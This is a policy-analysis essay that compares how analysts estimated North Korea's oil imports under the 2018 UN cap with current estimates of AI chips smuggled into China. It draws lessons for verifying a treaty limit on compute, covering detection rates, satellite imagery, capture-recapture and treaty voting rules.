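North Korean gasoline prices fell by 44 per cent between late March and late July 2018, while the United States was counting tankers into Nampo. Diesel was cheap too. The Yuk Tung's cargo cost a smuggler about $99 a barrel at sea that October, or roughly 75 cents a kilogram. If it was diesel, drivers in Pyongyang had paid only about 10 cents a kilogram more in July. In a severe shortage the gap would be far wider. In October 2017, after the Security Council first limited oil sales, North Korean diesel cost 4.29 times the Singapore price, according to Kim's *Finding Loopholes in Sanctions* (2020), a Korea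 Development Institute study.

Kim used monthly prices in three cities from 2010 to 2018 to estimate what fuel should have cost, given the price of rice, the exchange rate, Chinese export prices and declared imports. Kim attributes the difference between actual and estimated prices to sanctions. This difference was large from May 2017, but it disappeared for diesel by the end of that year and for gasoline by the middle of 2018. The 2018 deliveries cannot explain diesel's recovery, because it happened before the cap took effect and before the first port call in the American table.

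Prices also react to news. In April 2014, gasoline and diesel prices doubled on rumours that China had stopped sending crude oil, although it probably had not. Katzeff Silberstein (2019), in *Case Study*, found that the first price spike of 2017 coincided with the Chinese state oil company CNPC announcing that it was reducing deliveries.

The outlets do not always agree on gasoline prices. Asiapress (2019) put the 2018 peak above $2.65 a litre, or about $3.50 a kilogram, against $2.22 in the Reuters analysis. Gasoline also cost over 50% more in December 2018 than in July, even though the Panel had found ship-to-ship transfers becoming more frequent since September. It is fair to call prices stable over the longer term, but not in 2018.

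Even truly stable prices would not show that imports were high, because several other things could have kept them down:

- **Lower demand.** With coal exports banned, fewer trucks had to carry coal from the mines to the ports. Von Hippel and Hayes also estimate that the diesel burned in generators halved between 2016 and 2018, a saving of about 155,000 tons, or 1.2 million barrels.
- **More fuel from the refinery.** They estimate that the new unit at Sinuiju gave North Korea 95,000 more tons of light fuels in 2017 than in 2016. That is about 730,000 barrels, more than the cap itself.
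- **More crude oil.** In July 2018 a source in Beijing told the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo that China had raised the flow through its pipeline from the summer level of 30,000 to 40,000 tons a month to the winter level of 80,000. At the refinery's estimated yields, the extra crude would make about 14,000 tons of gasoline a month. Russia and China had declared about that much refined fuel for the whole year up to July.
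- **Stocks.** North Korea may have drawn down its reserves. Von Hippel and Hayes allow for this, but they have no data and leave changes in stocks blank for every year.

In Daily NK's *Why are fuel prices falling in North Korea*, a researcher at the Korea Energy Economics Institute attributed the stable prices to illegal transfers at sea, but a resident of Pyongyang said the real reason was unclear. Kim also used the Panel's tanker tables to explain the recovery in prices. Prices can't be an independent check on the tanker counts if the counts are used to explain them.

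### Customs records and filling stations

Chinese customs statistics have recorded no crude oil exports to North Korea since 2014, yet China told the UN that it had supplied 525,000 tons between December 2017 and November 2018. A blank in the customs data is therefore not evidence that China shipped no oil.

Customs records for refined products are little better. According to Kim, Chinese customs show no gasoline or diesel going to North Korea after October 2017, although China was reporting refined products to the Committee in those months. Customs data can also contain large errors. For example, Von Hippel and Hayes doubt a record of India selling North Korea 800,000 tons of gasoline in 2008 and suspect the buyer was South Korea.

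Customs figures are more useful for the years before the cap. Countries recorded 278,000 tons of refined products going to North Korea in 2016, while the American and South Korean governments estimated the total at 4.5 million barrels, or about 600,000 tons. If those figures are right, more than half of the trade was already unrecorded. Kim trusts the 4.5 million figure because both governments gave it, but they are close allies and may have been repeating a single estimate.

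Some researchers have looked for signs of fuel use in satellite images. *UN Report Shows Continued Illicit Oil Imports* (2020), a post on a blog about North Korea, identified 122 filling stations, at least 74 of them built under Kim Jong Un. It used the size of the tanks at one station in Wonsan to estimate how much fuel all 122 would need. But the stations are not evidence that imports exceeded the cap. The 500,000 barrels allowed each year would give each station about 1,800 litres a day, enough to fill about 45 cars, and the refinery at Sinuiju makes far more gasoline than that.

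Von Hippel, Hayes and Tasa (2020) estimated North Korea's oil storage capacity. Capacity limits how much fuel the country could have saved up before the cap, and so how far stockpiles can explain the stable prices. It can't be used to work out annual imports, because a tank that operators refill twelve times a year looks the same from orbit as one they fill once.

### How much fuel did the country need?

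Von Hippel and Hayes estimated consumption with an energy balance, a table in which supply (refinery output plus imports) has to equal use. They estimated use sector by sector, from vehicle and generator imports, visitors' accounts and other analysts' work. Their balance for 2018 includes 13,027 terajoules of imported refined products, which is about 313,000 tons, or 2.4 million barrels, at their rate of about 24 tons per terajoule.

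Their text gives a lower figure. Their 160,000 tons of unreported imports plus the declared deliveries come to roughly 200,000 tons, or 1.5 million barrels. They don't explain the difference. Part of it may be undeclared Russian fuel, which they estimated separately at 83,000 tons for 2017, and they may have carried that estimate forward.

They relied partly on the tanker counts, using the half-full scenario, extended to December, as their upper limit on unreported imports in 2018. But their figures allow a rough test that uses no tanker data. They estimate that North Korea had 24,863 terajoules of diesel in 2016, from its refinery and from abroad, and that the refinery made 7,163 terajoules in 2018. Even if North Korea had imported the full 500,000 barrels allowed under the cap that year, all of it diesel, its total diesel supply would have fallen by 60 per cent in two years, yet visitors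 reported only modest fuel shortages.

This is the best evidence outside the tanker counts that imports passed the cap, although it depends on the 2016 figure. Their estimate of all refined imports for that year is about 711,000 tons, well above the 600,000 that the two governments gave, so the fall may have been less steep. The error could also go the other way. Their figure for crude oil in 2018 is 190,000 tons higher than China reported. If China's number is right, the refinery made about 114,000 fewer tons of gasoline, diesel and kerosene than they estimated, and North Korea would have needed about 900,000 more barrels from abroad to meet the same demand.

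The consumption estimate once came before the tanker data. In early September 2020, von Hippel and Hayes projected that the border closure would cut that year's refined imports by more than half, to about 1.2 million barrels. The American count then put deliveries by the end of September at over 1.5 million barrels, even assuming the tankers were only one third full. The projection relied on assumptions about the lockdown, so it is weak evidence against the count. But it does show that the consumption estimate did not match the tanker count when it was not adjusted to fit it.

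The 2016 total is more useful for checking the highest estimates. If the tankers of 2020 were 90 per cent full, North Korea received over 4 million barrels in nine months, or more than 5.3 million a year. That is more than the 4.5 million the two governments give for 2016, even though North Korea had closed its borders and cut back on transport in 2020. For 2018, full tankers plus declared fuel make 4.1 million barrels. With the refinery's extra output, the country would have had at least as much fuel as in 2016, which is hard to reconcile with a gasoline price that stayed unusually high into the spring. An average load of 90 per cent therefore looks too high in both years, unless the 2016 total is a serious underestimate.

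The diesel calculation makes it hard to believe that imports stayed within 500,000 barrels in 2018, but it cannot distinguish between the lower estimates of 1.5 million and 2.4 million. The two measured cargoes differ too much to help.

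## How are hidden AI chips estimated today?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it needs some idea of how many chips still get through to judge whether the controls work. Evidence of smuggling has also led to new rules. On 16 November 2026, after reports linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore to banned chips in China, the Commerce Department imposed licensing requirements on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. International limits on AI training, like those proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also require inspectors to find covert compute, meaning chips that someone holds or uses without a required declaration.

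*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the closest existing counterpart to the tanker counts. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (660,000 "H100-equivalents") into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts convert other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

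Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country. It leaves out banned chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, because renting them is generally legal.

Smuggled chips must be diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then passed on to buyers in China. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total twice, once from each of these stages.

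### From known cases to a total

For the first route, Epoch AI used indictments and news investigations to list public allegations from 2024 and 2025 of chip diversion to China. The 12 cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a college student and six chips. In the largest, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The second largest, at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate only about 86,000. These two cases make up about nine tenths of the total H100-equivalents.

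Epoch AI then discounted the sum, because an allegation can be false and a diverted chip may never reach China. The Supermicro indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, but it also says that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the servers that arrived. For Megaspeed, it used a range of zero to 50,000 chips. A further discount, with a median of 80 per cent, accounts for inaccurate reporting in general.

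The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to light:

total diverted = (alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reporting) ÷ detection rate

The median detection rate is about 25 per cent, so this step multiplies the discounted sum by four. The American tanker count had no such correction.

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent for the rate, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5. The note's figures are more consistent with each other, because the median is 2.45 times the low end and the high end is 2.45 times the median. This is the pattern expected if the model drew the rate from a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve that is symmetrical in ratios). The simulation therefore probably used 10 to 60 per cent, but Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference.

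The table below divides two starting figures by these rates. The second figure roughly applies Epoch AI's discounts by taking the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges, which lowers the sum to about 190,000, and multiplying that sum by 80 per cent.

| Starting figure (H100-equivalents) | 10% detected | 25% detected | 60% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations: 282,000 | 2.82 million | 1.13 million | 470,000 | 353,000 |
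| After rough discounts: 152,000 | 1.52 million | 608,000 | 253,000 | 190,000 |

Lowering the rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the total by eight. At the median rate, the undiscounted allegations give 1.13 million, more than twice Epoch AI's published median of 530,000 for this route. The discounts account for most of the gap. The rest presumably arises because Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and computes a total. The median of those totals need not equal the total calculated from the median inputs. The headline figure of 660,000 is higher because it also includes the second route.

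The published 90 per cent interval for the first route is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate gives a range of 190,000 to 1.52 million (lower row of the table), so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

Nobody has measured what share of AI chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's estimate drew partly on research into other offences, which found that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI also argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender learn about earlier shipments too. That is reasonable, but these offences are only loosely comparable to chip smuggling. Two schemes account for most of the known total, so the true rate depends mostly on whether other schemes of that size remain undetected. If reporters and prosecutors have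 already found all the big ones, the rate is well above 25 per cent.

News since April has given reasons both to lower and to raise the estimate. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, but did not say how many it found in the warehouses. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all of its chips are outside China, the rough calculation at a 25 per cent detection rate falls from 608,000 to about 430,000.

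However, Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how far these overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If none do, adding them all to the list of allegations and still dividing by a 25 per cent detection rate would raise the estimate by 960,000 chips before discounts. But the estimate may already include many of these chips among the three quarters assumed to be undetected. A newly exposed case should therefore raise the detection rate as well as the number of alleged chips. If the rate stays fixed, better investigation alone will raise the estimate.

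### Sellers multiplied by sales

The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers look for customers openly. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. Epoch AI estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer reports gave a number. It used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller's volume. This range is wide because the evidence is mostly remarks by sellers. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

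For 2024, the geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters can find, which raises the figure to about 143,000. The simulation gives more weight to a few very large sellers, which raises the average. Its published figure for 2024, which combines both routes, is 169,000 chips.

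As a compromise, Epoch AI's model lets each seller's volume vary individually but also applies a shared random factor that moves them all up or down. Drawing one average volume for the whole market would make the total implausibly uncertain, while drawing every seller's volume separately would let the errors cancel out and make the total look far too certain. The same issue came up in estimating tanker loads.

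Epoch AI treated April to July 2025 separately because during those months the United States also blocked the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in that period and that a single seller moved almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI therefore set the upper limit for sellers at 40,000 chips a year during the ban.

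### How far the two routes agree

The seller route gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The first route gives a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The heavy overlap is only modest support for either estimate, because intervals that each span a factor of nine or ten are very likely to overlap anyway. The estimates also share sources. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale had come through the Supermicro scheme.

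Epoch AI combined the routes by averaging the simulated totals from each, with more weight on the first because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the second route's median, because both distributions have a long tail of very high totals and one very high draw is enough to make an average high. Averaging also narrows the interval. Its upper end is about five and a half times its lower end, compared with nine or ten times for the separate routes.

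That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two routes are independent, which is doubtful because the routes share sources. If Epoch AI had picked one of the two totals at random in each run, the median would have fallen between 530,000 and 700,000 and the interval would have run from about 200,000 to about 2 million. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, which is a little strong because the range from one of its own routes starts at 180,000.

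### The estimates before it

The sellers-times-volume method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist's median forecast for the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was 12,500. After a year of press investigations, they raised their median to about 140,000.

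Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Among listings that gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives roughly 100,000 chips. They treat this mainly as evidence that the market exists, since some listings were probably fake.

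In their model's second pathway, smugglers run a real cloud company abroad that buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverts 40 to 99 per cent of them. The model included only a 20 per cent chance that this pathway operated alongside the first in 2024. The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list look much like this pathway, since both involve a Southeast Asian company buying on that scale.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figure into 2025. The table compares the earlier estimates, from CNAS for 2024 and Zakaria for 2025, with Epoch AI's, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

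| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's median is 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100-equivalents, because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest models. The mix of models affects the estimate as the conversion factor did for oil, but much more strongly. In Epoch AI's list, an older A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, while a B200 seems to count as about 2.5.

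The three estimates are close, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI modelled its seller route on the CNAS method, and Grunewald and Fist both gave Epoch AI feedback.

### Trade records and electricity

Customs data offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the value per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and Malaysia is only one route. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, because Malaysia may record a server sent through Hong Kong, for example, as an export to Hong Kong, while China records its origin as Malaysia.

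Counting only documented transactions produces a much smaller estimate. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The shipments are worth about 0.5% as much as the servers in the Supermicro case, so an official who insisted on proof of every transaction, as Russia did over oil, would conclude that there is hardly any smuggling.

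Comparing chips' power needs with local data centre capacity can show that the chips are not where their owner is supposed to keep them. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

### What satellites can see of a data centre

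A data centre's chips are indoors, but much of its power and cooling equipment stands outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites, including Colossus, a facility in Memphis, Tennessee, run by the AI company xAI. Analysts could identify its substations, gas turbines and cooling units. Epoch AI counted the cooling units and estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity is 300 megawatts.

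Converting power to a chip count requires an assumption about which chips the building holds, because the images do not show them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 200 to 500 megawatts would run between 154,000 and 385,000 H100s, a range that includes xAI's stated 200,000 chips. But performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, according to the same paper. If the building held chips two years newer, the same power would support more than two and a half times as much computing, or nearly a million H100-equivalents at the top of the range.

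Satellite images are better for following construction. In April 2025 the company building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. Before the roof goes on, images may also show how many rows of equipment the builders have planned. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, however, imagery is poorly suited to discovering unknown sites, because even large data halls can look like generic buildings.

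*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be to escape detection. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The estimate relies on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, all of Epoch AI's 660,000 would fit into 66 sites of 10,000 each, at the edge of what the classifier could find.

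That test did not involve deliberate hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Builders could put them underground or on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a submerged site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, and that maintenance might reveal it. Investigators can also look for purchases, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden sites.

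### Counting chips at the factory

Counting from production does not require a detection rate, because the analyst subtracts the chips with known owners from the total made. Few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Chinese output is harder to count because outsiders have to infer it. Grunewald and Fist started from reports that TSMC had made 2 to 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei's AI chips. With two dies per finished chip and a 75 per cent success rate in packaging, that gives 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. For dies made in China, the research firm SemiAnalysis started from the capacity of the chipmaker SMIC, conservatively 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Its baseline forecast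 assigns at most 20,000 of those wafers to Huawei's AI chips, so the total would more than double if SMIC used all its advanced capacity for them. The estimate also depends on an assumed yield, the share of dies that work.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply the subtraction worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

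But identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is. Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing just 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. Megaspeed was the known buyer of its 136,000 chips, so all of them would have counted as traced even when Nvidia could not find 50,000 of them.

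## Which lessons of the oil cap carry over to limits on compute?

A government checking a limit on AI chips would start much as the United States did with oil. The other side would declare one amount, the government's analysts would find some more, and the rest would be unknown. The arithmetic is similar enough that people could easily repeat the mistakes of 2018. But chips last for years and come from a handful of factories, which gives inspectors some help they didn't have with diesel.

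### A lower bound needs a sure minimum for every item

The United States presented its low estimate for 2018, 1.3 per cent over the cap, as a minimum, but the true total would have been lower if a few of the port calls it counted had brought in no foreign fuel. A sum of sightings is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if no item's true value can be smaller than the figure entered for it.

A sure minimum is hard to set for data centres, and strictly it is zero for any building that nobody has entered. Suppose a satellite image shows an undeclared building that draws 130 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s. If the chips inside are two years older than the H100, the same power runs only about 39,000 H100-equivalents, because performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If half the halls are also empty, the figure halves, and if the building turns out to mine cryptocurrency,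 the figure is zero.

Adding up only certain minimums can give a total too small to be useful. The diverted shipments that C4ADS documented are solid evidence, but alone they would suggest hardly any smuggling. For a more useful figure, analysts have to give a probability instead of a guarantee and separate two kinds of error. Some sites will be fuller than expected and others emptier, but these differences mostly cancel out over many sites. A wrong guess about which generation of chips China or another buyer is getting shifts the estimate for every site in the same direction, as a wrong load factor did for every tanker.

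### A hypothetical chip cap

The width of an estimate matters less than where the limit falls within it. Consider a hypothetical treaty that limits a country to 1 million H100-equivalents. The country declares 700,000. Other governments find another 100,000 at sites that appear in no declaration. Dividing those by an assumed detection rate gives the undeclared total:

total = declared chips + (sighted undeclared chips ÷ detection rate)

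The table applies the detection rates from Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and adds the rate at which the total equals the cap.

| Detection rate | Undeclared chips | Total | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 70% over |
| 25% | 400,000 | 1,100,000 | 10% over |
| 33.3% | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | equal |
| 60% | 167,000 | 867,000 | 13% under |
| 80% | 125,000 | 825,000 | 17.5% under |

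To judge this case, we only need to know whether the detection rate is above or below one third, which is the number of sighted chips divided by the room left under the cap (100,000 ÷ 300,000). Publishing that break-even rate would be more honest than picking one row of the table, because readers could see that a breach requires a detection rate below one third.

The same 100,000 sighted chips would be stronger or weaker evidence of a breach if the country had declared a different number. If it had declared 950,000, the total would exceed the cap even if the analysts had found every undeclared chip. If it had declared 400,000, the total would exceed the cap only if they had found less than a sixth of the undeclared chips. The oil estimates changed in a similar way between May and August 2018, when additional port calls made the choice of load factor matter much less.

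A single detection rate for all sites is also a simplification. Analysts find large data centres much more often than small ones, so they should estimate each size separately.

### Agree on the units first

The Committee agreed on formulas for converting tons to barrels in January 2021, three years after the cap took effect. By then everyone knew whom each formula would help. The highest reasonable conversion factor for oil is about 30 per cent above the lowest. The choice of formula matters more for chips, because a new model can provide several times as much compute as an old one.

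*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines its unit of compute, the H100-equivalent, as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The treaty would require monitoring of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory. The choice of measure can decide whether a cluster is monitored. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but 20 per cent more memory, so 100 of them equal about 15 H100s by speed, just below the threshold, and 120 by memory.

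The draft also settles some smaller questions that could otherwise cause years of argument. It counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it requires owners to give 14 days' notice before moving any. But it leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, and the drafters describe their numbers as guesses.

Other proposals use different thresholds and units. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Three of those four state a computing speed at which monitoring or licensing should begin. Converted at the draft treaty's rate, these speeds are 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents. The two higher limits would halve if they refer to 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

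Arms control offers a precedent for agreeing on an assumption in advance. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The treaty therefore assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18 and three for the American Minuteman III. Multiplying missiles by warheads is like multiplying tankers by loads, except that both governments had agreed on the number of warheads per missile before anyone counted. Inspectors could examine a few missiles each year to check that they carried no more than the agreed number.

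The START numbers were deliberately inaccurate in places. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Both sides preferred a rough rule because they could apply it without the disputes an exact one would cause. If Resolution 2397 had said that every undeclared tanker counts as half full, North Korea's total in the July 2018 table would have been 759,794 barrels, and Russia could have disputed only whether the port calls had happened.

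A chip treaty could do the same by assigning a value to each chip model, and an agreed number of H100-equivalents per megawatt to any building that inspectors have not entered. The values would need frequent updating because a new generation of chips arrives every year or two, while missile types stay in service for decades.

### Estimating what nobody saw

The detection rate in the hypothetical case is an assumption, as it was in Epoch AI's estimate. There is a way to measure it. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch shows roughly what share of all the fish they caught the first time. This is called capture-recapture, and it works with any two lists of the same kind of thing:

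total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

Suppose satellite analysts list 60 undeclared sites, investigators working from sales records list 40, and 20 sites are on both lists. The satellite analysts found half of the investigators' sites. If they also found half of the sites the investigators missed, their 60 sites are half of the total, which is 120. Together the two groups found 80 different sites, so about 40 remain undetected and the combined detection rate is two thirds.

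The method fails when the two lists are not independent, meaning that a site on one list is more or less likely than other sites to be on the other. Suppose there are 200 sites, 40 large and 160 small, and each group finds nine in ten of the large ones but only one in ten of the small ones. Each list would then have about 52 sites, and about 34 would be on both. The formula would give a total of about 80, less than half the true number, because both groups tend to miss the same sites. The total is also too low if the groups share tips. If they divide the territory between them, few sites appear on both lists and the formula gives far too high a total.

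Estimating large and small sites separately fixes the first problem in principle, but the two lists of small sites have only 16 entries each, with an expected overlap of 1.6. If two sites appear on both lists, the estimate is 128. If one does, it is 256, and if none do, the formula is undefined. Every version of the estimate also leaves out any site that neither group could ever find.

The 2018 oil data might have allowed such a check. In July the United States listed tankers arriving in port, and in November another government gave the Panel images of tankers loading at sea. Matching the voyages would have shown how many of the recorded pickups the port list had missed. But the list had no dates, and most of the port calls on it were by ships already under sanctions. If both governments were watching the same known ships, the matches would have made detection look better than it was. The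 smuggling cases in Epoch AI's two lists have the same weakness, because both lists depend heavily on news reports.

Chips are easier to match than tankers because they carry serial numbers. The draft treaty would record these, where available, in a register, which inspectors could compare with chips found elsewhere, such as in repair shops. If 400 of 500 chips in the shops were on the register, that would suggest that the country had declared 80 per cent of its stock. With 700,000 chips declared, the estimated total would be 875,000. This is probably too low, since owners of undeclared chips have reason to avoid places that inspectors visit.

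### Separating the count from the consequences

In 2018, accepting the American total in effect meant stopping lawful fuel sales, so a government that wanted to keep selling had to contest the count. Russia's hold blocked both the total and the halt in sales. A treaty could instead have a technical body publish a total and its range, using an agreed method, and let governments decide separately how to respond. Russia might still have disputed the tanker evidence under such a treaty, but it could have opposed the halt without doing so.

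The UN partly separated fact-finding from decision-making, since the Panel reported and the Committee decided. But the Panel had no standard of proof, and its survival depended on governments it investigated. A separate fact-finder for compute limits would need a standard of proof and a more secure mandate.

The draft treaty requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering, and each country also runs its own checks. But the Executive Council, whose initial members are those two countries, decides whether anyone has violated the treaty. It must also approve any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) by consensus. As written, this seems to let either country block an inspection on its own territory, much as Russia and China could block decisions in the Committee.

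The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention uses the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a suspected country cannot block one alone. The convention's rule seems the better one to copy, although no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a real dispute.

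The draft gives governments another way around a blocked Council. As a last resort, a country with "credible evidence" of a serious violation may take protective action itself, including military strikes, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. No single member could stop enforcement, but each government would be acting on its own estimate. The standard of proof has to be stricter than for oil, because a mistaken finding about chips could lead to an attack on a data centre, whereas China and Russia would have lost a few months of lawful sales from a mistaken finding about oil.

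### Oil burns and chips last

North Korea's allowance reset every January, so a six-month hold was enough to make the American request pointless. A limit on chips would apply to a stock, so an excess would not be cleared each year. Late evidence would still be useful because the chips would probably still be there, whereas a tanker that nobody sees during its day or two in port is gone. If inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of finding a given site each year, and each year's search is independent, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding it within four years.

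Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if inspectors can track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. But if tracking fails, the missed chips add up from year to year.

Delay could also do more harm under a compute limit than under the oil cap. The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Its drafters calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach that amount in about 12 days and 100 would reach it in 117. A hold as long as the one in 2018 would give either cluster enough time to reach the limit.

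Better software lets the same chip do more work, whereas a barrel of diesel does the same work every year. According to the draft treaty, improvements in algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given AI capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 37,000 after three years to have the same effect. The draft would restrict research into better algorithms partly for this reason. Without those restrictions, a chip limit would have to be lowered on a schedule, and estimates accurate enough for the first cap would be too rough for the later ones.

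### Production as an upper bound

Nobody could put an upper limit on North Korea's fuel imports, because any refinery in the region might have been the source. For chips, factory records can provide one. If production and customs records in the hypothetical case showed that at most 900,000 H100-equivalents could have reached the country, the total would be below the cap, even though the sightings alone were consistent with up to 1.7 million. At most 200,000 chips would then be undeclared, and analysts had found 100,000 of them, so the detection rate would be at least 50 per cent.

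The weak point is that a small percentage error in a large total is a large number of chips. Companies have produced 20.2 million AI chips so far, and a 5 per cent error in tracing them would be about a million chips, as many as the whole hypothetical cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had not matched 4.5 million chips to a named company, and attributed 1.12 million of those to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

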